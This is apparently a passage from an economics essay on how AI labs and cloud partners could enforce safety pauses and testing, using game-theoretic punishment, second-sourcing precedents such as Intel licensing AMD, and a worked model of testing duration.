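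The agreements worked well when punishment hurt the punisher much less than the cheat. In the lower part of the range, the most successful developers signed, kept their word if the other developer signed, and punished cheats. If the other refused to sign, they worked unsafely, so refusing brought no advantage. When punishment hurt the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

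A lab and a cloud partner have unusually good ways to slow each other down, because the partner can withhold chips and the lab can withhold its newest research. But each would lose income by doing so, which makes this the expensive kind of punishment in the model. A court or regulator might therefore be a better enforcer.

The threat to race if the partner refuses is harder to use in practice. A lab that wants to slow down because it fears its own next model may not be willing to race, and its partner may know that. If the lab is willing, a partner can block the slowdown by never signing. The theoretical model also assumes that a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer who took the risk, so it leaves out shared catastrophe.

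A pact among more than two companies needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that stops on training and release should begin once a set number of labs have signed, as some treaties do. For this remedy, which companies sign matters more than how many, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon was part of the White House accord. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Suleyman told Fortune in September 2026 that "now's the time for coordination" but wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a pact.

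### Inviting a second supplier

Suppliers sometimes create their own competitors to make a promise believable. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini explained why in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988). The problem is again hold-up, but the roles are the reverse of those in the printing-press example. The customer invests first, and the supplier can then demand more.

Suppose a new chip is worth 100 to a computer maker, which must first spend 30 on redesigning its machines. Once that money was spent, a sole supplier would charge 100, leaving the computer maker with a loss of 30. The computer maker would therefore not redesign its machines, and the supplier would sell nothing. If the supplier licenses a rival and competition holds the price at 60, the computer maker gains 10 and goes ahead, and the supplier shares the sales with the rival.

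Andrea Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) makes a similar argument about quality. If a contract can't specify quality, such as prompt delivery, a supplier can license a competitor so that both have to keep standards up. Intel did something like this in the early 1980s. IBM wanted a second supplier for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed AMD to make it. When Intel introduced its 386 processor in 1985, it no longer needed to reassure buyers this way and kept production to itself.

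A lab could use the same method to get its partner to accept a pause. The partner fears that the lab will use a pause to pressure it. The lab could let a second company host its current model and require that company to keep supplying the partner during the pause. The partner would then have another source for the current model, but not for future ones. It would have less to lose from a pause, which weakens the first link, and less reason to build a replacement.

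Microsoft's behaviour counts against this idea. It already had the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032 but still started a programme to build stronger ones, because secure access to an ageing model is not enough for a company that expects its rivals to have better ones. The second host could also train the model further unless its licence forbade that.

### When a partner's alternative supports caution

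Shepard's argument also suggests that the partner's threat to leave could make a lab more careful, but only if the partner wants more testing than the lab would otherwise do. Suppose customers pay more for a well-tested model, so that after *t* months of testing the lab and its partner can divide 100 + 4*t* − 0.4*t*². The lab alone pays for testing, at 1 a month. If they divide the money equally, the lab gets only half of what testing adds and stops testing after 2.5 months.

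Now suppose the partner could earn 60 by switching to a careful rival. The lab has to pay the partner 60 and keeps everything above that, so it tests for 3.75 months. In the original example, a binding option made the lab wait less because the lab bore the whole cost of waiting. Here the lab also receives the whole gain from testing, so it tests longer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect some customers to behave like this partner. A hospital or bank has to justify its decisions to patients or regulators, so it may prefer a lab that can show who checked the model and who could have stopped it. The paper adds that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and owners ask these questions and act on the answers. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for this kind of review, which gives them a commercial reason to expect demand for it.

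The partner must also be able to tell careful testing from a reassuring report, and the rival must in fact be more careful. The factories in Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, but they wanted clean reports, and the auditors supplied them. A cloud company has more reason to want the truth, but it may demand tests only for faults that would hurt its own customers and do nothing about dangers that would mainly affect other people.
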